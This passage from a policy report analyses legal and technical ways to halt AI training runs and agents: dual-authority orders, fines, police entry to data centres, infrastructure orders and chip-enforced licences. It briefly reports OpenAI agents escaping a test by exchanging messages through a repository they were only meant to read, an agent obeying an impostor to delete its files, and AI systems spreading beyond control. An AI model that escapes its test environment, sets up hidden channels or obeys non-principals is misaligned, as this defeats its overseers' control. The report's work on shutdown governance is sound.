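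The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. They can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they agreed and changed the classification of five. The study didn't classify any incident as impossible to stop even in principle, which suggests a broad definition of feasible. The true share of stops is probably higher than the study found, because a system that someone stops quietly before it does harm may never enter the database.

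The legal explanation fits worst where a halt on an advanced model would matter most. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, and in 51 of 64 cases involving physical harm. The study doesn't cover halts to training because the database records harm from deployed systems. The study's findings support giving authorities clearer powers over deepfakes and fraud, but for agents they give more support to requiring companies to build and maintain a working way to stop them.

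### One body or two

A second body, such as a court or prosecutor, is useful because it can refuse to enforce a halt that a regulator ordered on weak evidence or because a minister dislikes a company. But it can also wrongly refuse to enforce a justified halt. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that each body misjudges one case in ten, whether or not a halt is justified, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree would then cut wrongful halts from 10% to 1% of the cases that don't warrant one, but raise missed halts from 10% to 19% of the cases that do.

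| Who must agree to a halt | Unfounded halts that go ahead | Justified halts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two bodies, both of which must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Two bodies, either of which can order it | 19% | 1% |

If the two bodies' errors were independent, requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate unfounded halts and almost double the number of justified halts that fail. In practice, a judge who has only the developer's test results and the regulator's reading of them will often repeat the regulator's technical mistakes. But a judge with a secure post doesn't share a minister's political motives. The second body therefore protects better against political orders than against technical errors, which matters when the government doesn't disclose the evidence behind its order, as in June 2026.

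The case for having one body both order and police a halt rests mainly on speed and coordination. Several companies may each be able to stop only part of an agent. Perez says a single authority would have to stay in contact with all of them, put their actions in the right order and check that each had worked. He thinks this would be hard for one agency and harder for several.

More authorities also give an impostor more options for whom to impersonate. In one documented case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A cloud company that may receive urgent orders from a regulator, a court and a ministry needs a reliable way to verify who sent each one.

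But a single body is not always quick. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could ground aircraft on its own authority, yet it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. China acted on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA had also certified the aircraft, and Perez counts the certification process among the sources of the flaw. The two-day delay was short and may have been justified, but an agency that has approved a product has some reason to hesitate before condemning it. A second body would help here if it could order a halt on its own, but not if it could only veto one.

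For a training run, the better choice is the Clean Air Act's pattern with a shorter time limit. One body stops the run at once, and a second has to confirm the halt soon afterwards. A mistaken halt does more damage when hospitals or banks rely on a deployed model, so the second body should decide whether to confirm it sooner, and before the halt takes effect if the danger allows.

### Repairs that keep two bodies

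A deadline for the enforcing body is the simplest repair, but it only works if the law specifies what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. If the order lapses, a court can end a halt by doing nothing. If the order stands, the regulator can keep a halt in place without persuading a judge. For an emergency halt of a few days the order should probably stand, and for anything longer it should lapse. Perez notes a related gap in the AI Act, which limits the time a company has to correct a dangerous system but not the time an authority has to decide whether the system is dangerous. He would add a time limit for the authority's decision.

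Shared technical staff would help a court or police force that has nobody able to read a training log. But if the same specialists advise the regulator and the judge, the judge doesn't get an independent second opinion. It would be safer to give both bodies the same access to logs and machines and let each choose its own experts. The AI Act's panel of independent scientists has neither full access nor full independence, because it can't compel a developer to give it access and its members evaluate models only when the Commission appoints them.

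The cheapest repair is to write the order as a list of acts that an outsider can observe. Instead of telling Halden to stop training, the inspectorate could order the following:

- The cloud company Norvik closes the named account by 6 p.m. and confirms the time in writing.
- Halden lists every copy of the checkpoints and deposits one with a named custodian.
- Nobody copies, runs or further trains those checkpoints anywhere, under any name.
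- Norvik gives the inspectorate the usage records for those machines every day.

A court officer could check much of this without understanding the model. The list also gives Norvik a clear instruction, so its lawyers have less reason to wait. But a developer will look for something the list leaves out, as Apple did, so the order should also state its purpose, for example that no one is to make the model more capable until the inspectorate has tested it. Southwick's remark about the drilling injunction suggests that a written purpose can count where an implied one does not.

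If an order stays in force during review, a developer has no reason to appeal merely to gain time. British prohibition notices work this way, and the petition for reconsideration in the AI Kill Switch Act would too. The drawback is that a developer with a good case stays shut down while it argues, so the review has to be quick. The drilling case suggests it can be, since Feldman blocked the first moratorium about a month after the department imposed it. A month is still half of a run like Halden's, and a court that regularly handled AI halts could aim to rule within days.

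### Who may lift a halt

Perez found no AI law in force that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Aviation has a more developed practice. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines each lost an aircraft, before investigators had established a cause. The problem involved flight-control software and how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so Boeing and the airlines needed new software, new training, a regulatory review and recertification rather than just a replacement part.

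On 18 November 2020 the FAA rescinded the grounding order, which had set no end date. A new directive required specific corrective work on every aircraft "before further flight", so airlines could return each one to service when its own work was complete. They did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish. The FAA took the same approach after two battery incidents on Boeing's 787 in January 2013, letting each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method.

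An AI regulator could follow this pattern by publishing the conditions for a return, testing the repair and readmitting users in stages, starting with those it can supervise. The body that understands the repair should make the decision. Where a court has issued its own order, as in the Halden case, the judge can specify that the order ends when the inspectorate certifies the new safeguards, so the developer doesn't have to wait for another hearing. A hostile or overcautious inspectorate could withhold its certificate indefinitely, so the developer should be able to go to the court if the inspectorate hasn't decided by a fixed date.

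The FAA's order covered only American operators and airspace. Regulators elsewhere had grounded the MAX under their own powers, and each had to decide when it could return. Likewise, if several countries halted a model, its developer would need each country to lift its own order.

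## Penalties, police and physical control of data centres

A developer that defies a halt order usually expects to gain more from further training or sales than it will lose in penalties. A heavier penalty can change that. If it doesn't, someone has to stop the machines without the developer's help, possibly in a data centre that also houses other customers' computers.

### How large a fine has to be

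A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

chance of paying × size of the fine > gain from continuing.

A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed that rate by the end of July. The figure is an unaudited "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year. It covers everything the company sells, whereas a halt might affect only one model.

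| Law or bill | Largest fine | Compared with revenue of $65 billion a year | Expected cost if the chance of paying is one in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | 11% of each day's revenue | 5.6% of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | $10 million a day | 5.6% of each day's revenue | 2.8% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion, or 11 days' revenue | 5.5 days' revenue |

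If the halted model brings in 30 percent of the company's revenue and running it costs 40 percent of what it earns, keeping it online is worth about $32 million a day. The company would therefore profit from defiance even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act. It would probably pay less, because the bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the company's good faith, its earlier violations and whether it reported itself. A first offender with a respectable legal argument could expect a lower penalty.

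A fine that is small relative to revenue can still work if complying costs little. The same bill sets a lower maximum fine of $2 million a day for companies that fail to maintain a way to shut down their systems. That is about 1 percent of daily revenue in this example, but it adds up to $730 million a year, which is surely more than it costs to build and test a shutdown mechanism.

The EU's fine is a single capped sum of $1.95 billion, equal to 97 days of the maximum American fine. Once a company has incurred it, another day of defiance adds nothing unless the Commission opens a new case. A lump sum can therefore discourage a company from starting to defy an order, but a company already doing so has a reason to stop only if the penalty grows with time. The cap also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so for a company whose revenue had tripled since then, the fine would be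 worth less than four days of current sales.

The gain from continuing to train a model despite a halt is harder to estimate because it lies in the future. If finishing the model ahead of rivals raised Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by 1 percent, the gain would exceed 480 days of fines at $20 million a day. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of disobeying, because open defiance of a government would frighten some investors and customers.

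Fixed daily fines are hardest for smaller firms to pay. Halden, the developer in the invented case, had 17 days of training left when the order arrived. If the American bill covered Halden, training through those days could bring $340 million in fines, about five times the assumed $69 million cost of the whole run. Halden might not have the money. The British building firm that ignored a prohibition notice went into liquidation after its conviction, and if Halden also went into liquidation, its creditors might sell the finished weights to recover their losses.

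An authority can also reduce what a company gains by continuing. If the law required Halden to delete every checkpoint it made after receiving the order, and someone could verify the deletion, Halden would gain nothing from the extra training.

### Escalating fines and personal liability

A court can keep increasing a fine until a party complies. In 1988 the city council of Yonkers, New York, refused to pass a housing measure that the city had promised in a desegregation case. A federal judge held the city in contempt and fined it $100 for the first day, with the fine doubling each day. An appeals court capped the fine at $1 million a day. The council passed the measure in September, as the daily fine approached the cap.

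With the same method, a fine that started at $1 million would reach $256 million on the ninth day, more than the $65 billion company's daily revenue. The judge wouldn't have to estimate the developer's profit in advance. But a court can punish contempt only if someone has disobeyed a court order. Where a regulator's order binds the developer directly, the regulator would have to persuade a judge to issue a court order before these fines could begin.

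American courts also distinguish between a fine meant to compel obedience and one that punishes a past breach. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court set aside $52 million in contempt fines against a union that had broken a detailed set of rules during a strike. The Court held that the fines were criminal, so the union was entitled to a jury trial. A fine that accrues each day until someone performs a specified act can remain civil, and a judge can impose it without a jury. A judge who wants to use quick, rising fines against Halden should therefore order it to end a named job and hand over its checkpoints by a set hour. A long list of things Halden must never do would be harder to enforce this way.

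Shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, but managers serve their own prison terms. A judge can jail someone who is able to obey an order but refuses, and release them once they comply. In an AI halt, that person could be whoever holds the administrator credentials for the training run. Criminal punishment usually takes longer because it requires a trial. Export law and the FRONTIER Act provide for prison terms, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

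Senior managers may try to blame their engineers if a halt is not carried out. US food and drug law limits this kind of defence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food stored in a rat-infested warehouse because he had the authority to correct the problem, even though he had not put the food there himself. A similar rule for AI would give chief executives a strong reason to ensure that someone can carry out a halt at any hour.

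Personal penalties have drawbacks too. A manager who risks prison may shut down far more than the order requires, and one who lives abroad may not feel threatened. Courts have also been wary of penalising individuals too early. In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the Yonkers judge should have waited to see whether fining the city was enough before fining council members personally.

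### What police can do at a data centre

If penalties fail, officials may have to enter the data centre. In the United States, they normally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), but let them obtain warrants with a weaker justification than criminal investigators need. British safety inspectors can enter workplaces without a warrant and bring a police officer if they expect serious obstruction. This arrangement fits a halt that one body orders and another polices, because the inspector decides what has to stop and the officer only keeps people from interfering.

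American police can enter without a warrant in an emergency, for example to save a life. They may not have time to find a judge if an agent is attacking a hospital's computers, but they would have time if the threat is a training run that may produce a dangerous model in two weeks. A search warrant lets officers search a particular place for particular evidence and take it, but it doesn't by itself authorise them to operate the machines, so prosecutors would want a court order that expressly requires the shutdown.

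The police also need to know which data centre to go to. A developer may rent chips in several cities or move a job to another country overnight. Barnett and colleagues argue that an authority must know where AI chips are before it can inspect them or shut them down. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments from chip makers or inspecting data centres periodically. Chips that reliably report their own location are much further off, so for now an authority has to rely on sales records, registers and visits.

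Racks in a data centre look much alike. Training and serving customers use similar chips, and the customer's name is in the cloud company's software, not on the machine, so officers might take other customers' machines by mistake. In June 2011, FBI agents seeking the servers of one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne removed three racks from a data centre in Virginia. The *New York Times* reported at the time that unrelated websites went offline. Halden's 16,000 chips would also be too many to carry away sensibly, since they would fill 2,000 servers at the common arrangement of eight chips per server.

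It is safer for officers to bring an engineer who can identify the job and end it from a keyboard. The cloud company's staff know the system best, but their employer does business with the developer, so an authority that expects resistance should have its own specialist watch them. It should also have a list, agreed in advance, of which servers support essential services.

Officers also have to preserve evidence. Cutting the power erases the chips' working memory, including the latest state of the run and of any agents. In most cases the engineer should first block the developer's remote access and prevent new jobs from starting. The engineer can then copy the logs, save the final checkpoint and end the run, leaving the power on. If the system is attacking someone, the engineer has to cut its outside connections first, even if some evidence is lost.

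Someone then has to keep the saved checkpoint safe. An ordinary police evidence store is a poor place for something foreign intelligence services might want to steal. Encrypting the checkpoint would help, with the custodian holding the data and the court holding the key.

Some ways to interrupt an AI system can't be seen from the server room. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July 2026, they had been exchanging messages through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Only someone who knew OpenAI's software could have found this channel, and Perez points out that closing it would have been another way to interrupt the agents.

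Cutting power to the whole building would also take down other services, such as the hospital booking system in the Halden case. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. The supervising authority would need a similar plan so that it didn't depend on the system it was ordering offline. Preparing for such a rare event would cost money every year, but without these duties an authority may hesitate to use its power or cause serious harm when it does.

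### The Coreflood takedown

Coreflood was a program that criminals had installed on hundreds of thousands of computers, possibly more than two million, to steal financial information. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network controlled through its operators' servers. On 11 April 2011 federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown people who ran the botnet, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The court let the government seize 29 domain names and redirect the botnet's traffic to servers run by a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium.

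According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2011), the government seized five of the criminals' servers under search warrants on 12 April and put two substitutes into operation. Whenever an infected computer requested instructions, a substitute server sent Coreflood a command to stop running. eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* explains that the government did not need the computer owner's permission. An FBI official called the operation the first of its kind in the United States.

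Whenever a computer restarted, the program ran again until the computer contacted the server. The government therefore asked for another 30 days, according to eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix*. The court granted an injunction that authorised the FBI and the US Marshals to keep using a substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011).

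An FBI agent later testified that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. This was the government's own estimate, and the number of infected machines was hard to determine because one computer could contact the servers several times a day. Internet providers and antivirus companies also contributed to the decline by contacting victims and cleaning their computers. The FBI contributed too, using the substitute server to uninstall Coreflood from 19,000 machines. It needed the owners' consent to uninstall the program because, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*, the court order covered disabling it but not removing it.

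The operation involved at least four kinds of institution, and the court did not slow it down. The prosecutors brought a prepared technical plan, and no defendant came to court to dispute it. A developer like Halden would send lawyers and experts, so a judge would take longer. But an AI regulator could prepare in the same way, by giving the court a draft order that specified each command, who would issue it and what it would not affect.

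The police could stop Coreflood mainly because it was badly secured. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that the program was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check whether a command came from its real operators. A competent AI developer protects its systems against this kind of takeover. Police could send a stop command only if the developer or its cloud company gave them access, or if the law had already required the developer to set up a separate channel. Such a channel would attract criminals. Perez would have the system verify who sent the command and whether the sender had the authority to order that particular stop, using a mechanism that the AI agent can neither judge nor disable.

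### Orders to cloud, network and power companies

A regulator can often avoid a police raid by giving the halt order to a company that already controls part of the infrastructure. What the company can stop depends on which part it controls.

| Who receives the order | What it can do | Who else may lose service | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | End the job and close the account | Customers of the developer who rely on that account | Copies at another cloud company or on the developer's own chips |
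| Company that hosts models or connects agents to tools | Stop serving the model or refuse the agent's requests | Other users, if the company can't separate out the agent | The agent's program, using other models or tools |
| Network operator | Cut the site's outside connections | Everyone who uses the site remotely | Training inside the building |
| Electricity supplier | Disconnect the site | Every customer in the building | Machines on batteries or local generators |

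The enforcer should usually turn to the cloud company first because it can act most precisely. A network operator can stop users from reaching a deployed model, much as Brazilian internet providers blocked access to X, but a training run doesn't need the internet if its data are already in the data centre. Cutting the connection would shut out engineers who work remotely but might not stop the run.

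Electricity companies have experience of disconnecting large users. Texas' Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, makes large new customers accept being cut off during an emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The law protects the grid, so it gives officials no obvious right to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing. Kern also reports that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power, including a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. Power companies are therefore losing some of their control, since a site like that could keep training through a blackout.

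Perez proposes emergency legislation that would let the agency supervising an AI system order infrastructure companies to interrupt a specified activity when this is necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The orders could go to cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests. Each order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that the company had met them. It would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. Anyone affected could seek a prompt review.

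An order of this kind would have prevented much of the delay in the Halden case. An order addressed to Norvik, the cloud company, would have eased its lawyers' worry about damages, especially if the law also protected companies that obey in good faith. Perez adds that, before the system is deployed, a shutdown plan should bind everyone whose cooperation is needed. Otherwise the agency would have to work out during the emergency who controls what.

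The proposal fits a running agent better than a training run. Perez wrote it for "specified agentic activity", and it requires imminent harm. Halden's half-trained model had not attacked anyone, and its most worrying use was still weeks or months away. A legislature that wanted to stop training early would need a different trigger, such as a test result above a published limit. It would also need to give the developer stronger protection, because an official acting on a prediction is more likely to be wrong than one responding to an ongoing attack.

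### If the system has already spread

Barnett and colleagues list emergency measures for an AI system that runs without anyone's permission or is used by an attacker. An authority would first have to find the hardware, perhaps by tracing the system's internet address. If the system had copied itself onto personal computers or a botnet, the authority might never find every copy. Tools that detect AI-written text could help, but they can at most show that a system is active, not where it is running.

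A second group of measures would make it harder for the system to obtain resources. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that customers are real people or identified businesses. Security teams could look for weaknesses before the system can exploit them, and governments could warn the public not to help it. Most of these measures would also be useful against human criminals, which makes them easier to justify in advance. But identity checks would burden honest users and reduce their privacy.

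The most extreme options are switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics across a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons that spread through many computers. Barnett and colleagues don't claim that any of these would work. A pulse strong enough to disable home computers could also disable medical equipment, vehicles and the communications that officials need to coordinate the response, so it would be very hard to justify except against a danger of comparable size. A more practical suggestion is to build "circuit breakers" into stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a fault in one part doesn't spread through the rest. These would reduce the damage if the shutdown comes late or fails.

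### The Texas pause on new connections

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the Public Utility Commission, the state's electricity regulator, and ERCOT, which operates the state's main power grid, to keep new data centres off the grid until they had audited every project. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that Abbott cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water supplies. His reasons were unrelated to dangerous AI models. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90 percent of it for data centres, while the record demand in Texas is a little over 90 gigawatts.

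ERCOT acted the same day. It postponed its first group study of large projects and stopped approving power for new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott extended the pause by telling the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres. Other bodies carried out his orders without police, because a data centre that relies on the grid can't start until ERCOT lets it connect.

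The environmental agency had more trouble. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits went through anyway and that two campaign groups noticed. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. A government that orders a halt therefore has to check its own routine approvals as well as the companies.

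The pause made companies more willing to provide information. Before it, the Public Utility Commission had asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By 5 November, ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects. The surveys covered different groups, but the response rate most likely rose because Abbott had said that projects that failed to comply would be denied a grid connection. An AI regulator that needs test logs could use the same pressure if it controlled something the developer still wanted.

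It was less clear when the pause should end. Abbott had told the environmental agency to wait until ERCOT completed its review. On 13 November his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by 16 November the agency was processing permits again. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that the agency said the audit was complete. But ERCOT was still working on its findings. The governor's office had in effect decided that gathering the information was enough to end the pause, before anyone outside could read the results.

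The pause on grid connections apparently remained in force as of 28 November, when The National Law Review had found no public notice lifting it. ERCOT's two reports were due on 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them on 17 December. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who will replace him on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules.

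Existing data centres kept running throughout Texas's pause on data centre interconnections. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that new ones could also avoid the first order by generating all their own electricity or by building in one of the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. Kern cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the last two of eight buildings at a large AI campus in Abilene began operating around 1 November, three months into the pause. Oracle, which reports on the project to investors, has not confirmed this. Such a pause can limit how much computing power developers have in a year or two, but it can't interrupt a training run on chips they already have.

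A bill in Congress would apply a similar approach nationally. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The ban on upgrades goes further than the Texas order because it could prevent a developer from adding newer chips to an existing site. Centres already operating could continue to use their current equipment. The bill contains no fine, but it would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The permit condition would matter much less to a company that already had enough chips to finish its model than to one planning its next data centre.

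## Licences that can be withdrawn or allowed to lapse

A licence could give an AI regulator the advantage that Texas had over new data centres, which needed approval to connect to the grid. If anyone may train a model, the regulator has to act to stop a dangerous run, and it may need a court or the police. If the law requires a licence that expires, the developer needs a renewal to continue the run, and the regulator can end its permission by declining to grant one.

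Licences that can be withdrawn or allowed to lapse make the regulator less dependent on an enforcing body, but only where developers respect the law. Somebody still has to find and stop developers that train without a licence, unless the chips stop working when the licence runs out. Engineers have proposed chips that would do this, but so far regulators have had to rely on legal permits.

### The suspension of Cruise's permits

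On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over, seriously injuring her. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Cruise of failing to disclose the full details of the crash.

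On 24 October 2023 the California DMV, which licenses autonomous vehicles in the state, suspended Cruise's permits for testing without a driver and for offering driverless vehicles to the public. It did not need a judge's approval. According to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The department had found that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could apply for reinstatement only after meeting the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The company learned of the decision at 10.30 a.m. and, in a post quoted by Drive Tesla Canada's *California DMV suspends Cruise's autonomous vehicle permits amid safety concerns* (2023), announced that it would pause its driverless service in San Francisco.

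Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could work on repairs while its driverless cars stayed off the streets. An AI regulator could likewise suspend a developer's right to release a model but still allow supervised tests. The regulator could also copy the rule on misrepresentation. Halden, the developer in the invented case, would have had less reason to withhold its test logs for two days if it could have lost its licence for doing so.

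The DMV shared authority with the California Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates companies that run robotaxi services. The city of San Francisco had earlier asked the commission to make autonomous vehicles meet safety requirements before letting them expand in the city, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). After the DMV suspended Cruise's vehicles, the city again urged the commission to reverse the expansion. Cruise needed permission from both bodies to run its taxi business, so the DMV could stop the driverless service without the commission's agreement.

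A permit that stays valid until someone withdraws it still depends on the regulator being alert. Cruise's cars kept driving for 22 days after the collision, and an expiry date would have helped only if it had fallen within those days. Violations would also be harder for an AI regulator to spot than for the DMV. If Cruise had ignored the suspension, anyone could have seen a car with no driver on a public street, but a training run is hidden inside a building.

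In 2026 California gave the police a larger role. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April, which a paper for a California State Assembly hearing calls the most significant update since driverless permits began in 2018. Police officers can now send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Local officials can keep the vehicles out of certain areas during emergencies, according to Rodriguez's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The rules also require more safety evidence from manufacturers and leave the utilities commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The police notices create a record of bad driving that doesn't depend on the company's honesty,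 which the DMV lacked in 2023, although a notice doesn't take a car off the road.

### Proposals to license training

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Congress has not created such an agency, and Executive Order 14409 states that it does not create mandatory licensing for new models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter scheme, in which a national regulator or treaty body would set computing quotas. A developer that had used up its quota would need a new licence to continue.

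A legislature could license either the training run or the data centre. Refusing a licence for one run doesn't affect the data centre's other customers, but the regulator has to know which run is which. A data centre is easier to find, but closing it stops everyone's work. The law's reach would also depend on its size limit. A 2023 American order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Halden's 16,000 chips sustain 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Even if that is only 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, the cluster's maximum would be less than a sixth of the limit. A licence for runs above 10<sup>25</sup> total operations, the point at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would cover Halden, whose run needs about three times as many.

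Developers can also evade a limit on total computation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes four ways that earlier researchers identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model with less computation than the limit, train a new model with the help of a larger one, enlarge a model after a smaller first training run, or use the extra computation when the model answers questions. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have experts lower the limit whenever a model reached a set level of performance with less computation than before.

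One objection to licensing is its cost, most of which would come from delay. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, idle chips would cost Halden about $1.15 million a day. A regulator that took a week too long over a renewal would add $8 million, or 12 percent, to the cost of the run. A legislature can reduce that cost by making the regulator decide before the old licence expires, but the regulator would need enough staff to do so.

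Critics also fear that licences would protect established companies, and Altman's support for licensing did little to reassure them. If an application cost $2 million to prepare, it would add 3 percent to the cost of Halden's run but would hardly matter to a company with revenue of $65 billion. A high threshold would spare small developers, but it would not help a serious newcomer if the regulator froze new training while established companies kept selling their finished models. This seems the stronger form of the objection, and a regulator could meet it only by reviewing finished models too.

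The hardest objection concerns political control. A government has to put a halt order in writing, but it can let a licence lapse by leaving the application unanswered. The export licence requirement the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 already gave officials this kind of power over two finished models. A training licence would extend it to models that don't exist yet. The law could require written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal. It could also renew the licence automatically if the regulator stays silent, but the regulator would then have to act to stop the run, which removes the main advantage of expiry. A single automatic extension of a few days would be a reasonable compromise.

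### How a chip could check its own licence

Offline licensing would build the licence's expiry into the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a manufacturer could add by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number and a limit on how much work the chip may do. The regulator signs the file with a secret digital key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce new signatures.

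The process then runs as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, or has used its last allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the signature is genuine and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
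4. As the chip works, the meter counts down.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it does no further computing.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can collect licences by email and load them by hand. The design uses expiry instead of a "stop" signal because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. Blocking a renewal only makes the chip stop sooner.

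Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> of them, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a meter could count, such as arithmetic operations, energy or data sent to memory. Using several meters would make cheating harder, since someone who tampered with one would have to make the others agree. A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of their processors, is a commercial precedent.

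### How long a licence should last

Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second and the regulator issues licences for 30 days of work. Each licence must then allow

(4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

A chip with a 30-day licence can keep working for up to 30 days after the regulator decides to refuse renewal, or 15 days on average if the decision comes at a random moment. An allowance measured in FLOP lasts longer if the chip works more slowly, so a regulator that wanted a fixed end date would need the chip to contain a clock that its owner couldn't reset.

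With 30-day licences, Halden's second licence would begin on day 31 and cover the run until it ended on day 60, so the inspectorate's decision on day 43 would not stop the training. With weekly licences, the chips would stop at the end of day 49, about two days before the police and the cloud company's engineer stopped them in the original case, and nobody would have to enter the building. Daily licences would stop the run by day 44.

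Shorter licences need more frequent renewal, which creates more chances for mistakes. The table assumes that one renewal in a thousand accidentally fails for the whole cluster, perhaps because the regulator's server is down.

| Length of licence | Allowance per chip | Longest wait after a decision to refuse | Chance of an accidental stop in a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 1 hour | 76% |
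| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1 day | 6% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 7 days | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 1.04 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 30 days | 0.1% |

An accidental stop does limited harm to a training run, which can restart from its latest checkpoint. Stopping a deployed model that a hospital depends on does more harm, so a regulator should give such models longer licences or a guaranteed grace period.

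Chip owners could guard against mistakes by storing spare licences, but each spare would delay a real halt by as long as that licence lasts. An owner that expected a refusal might stockpile them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

The chip's memory may also limit how short a licence can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years could take a new licence only about every 18 days. He also suggests having the chip send a random number with each request and accept only a licence made for that number. The chip then wouldn't need to keep a record of old licences, but the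 regulator would have to answer every request.

### Licences that restrict only some work

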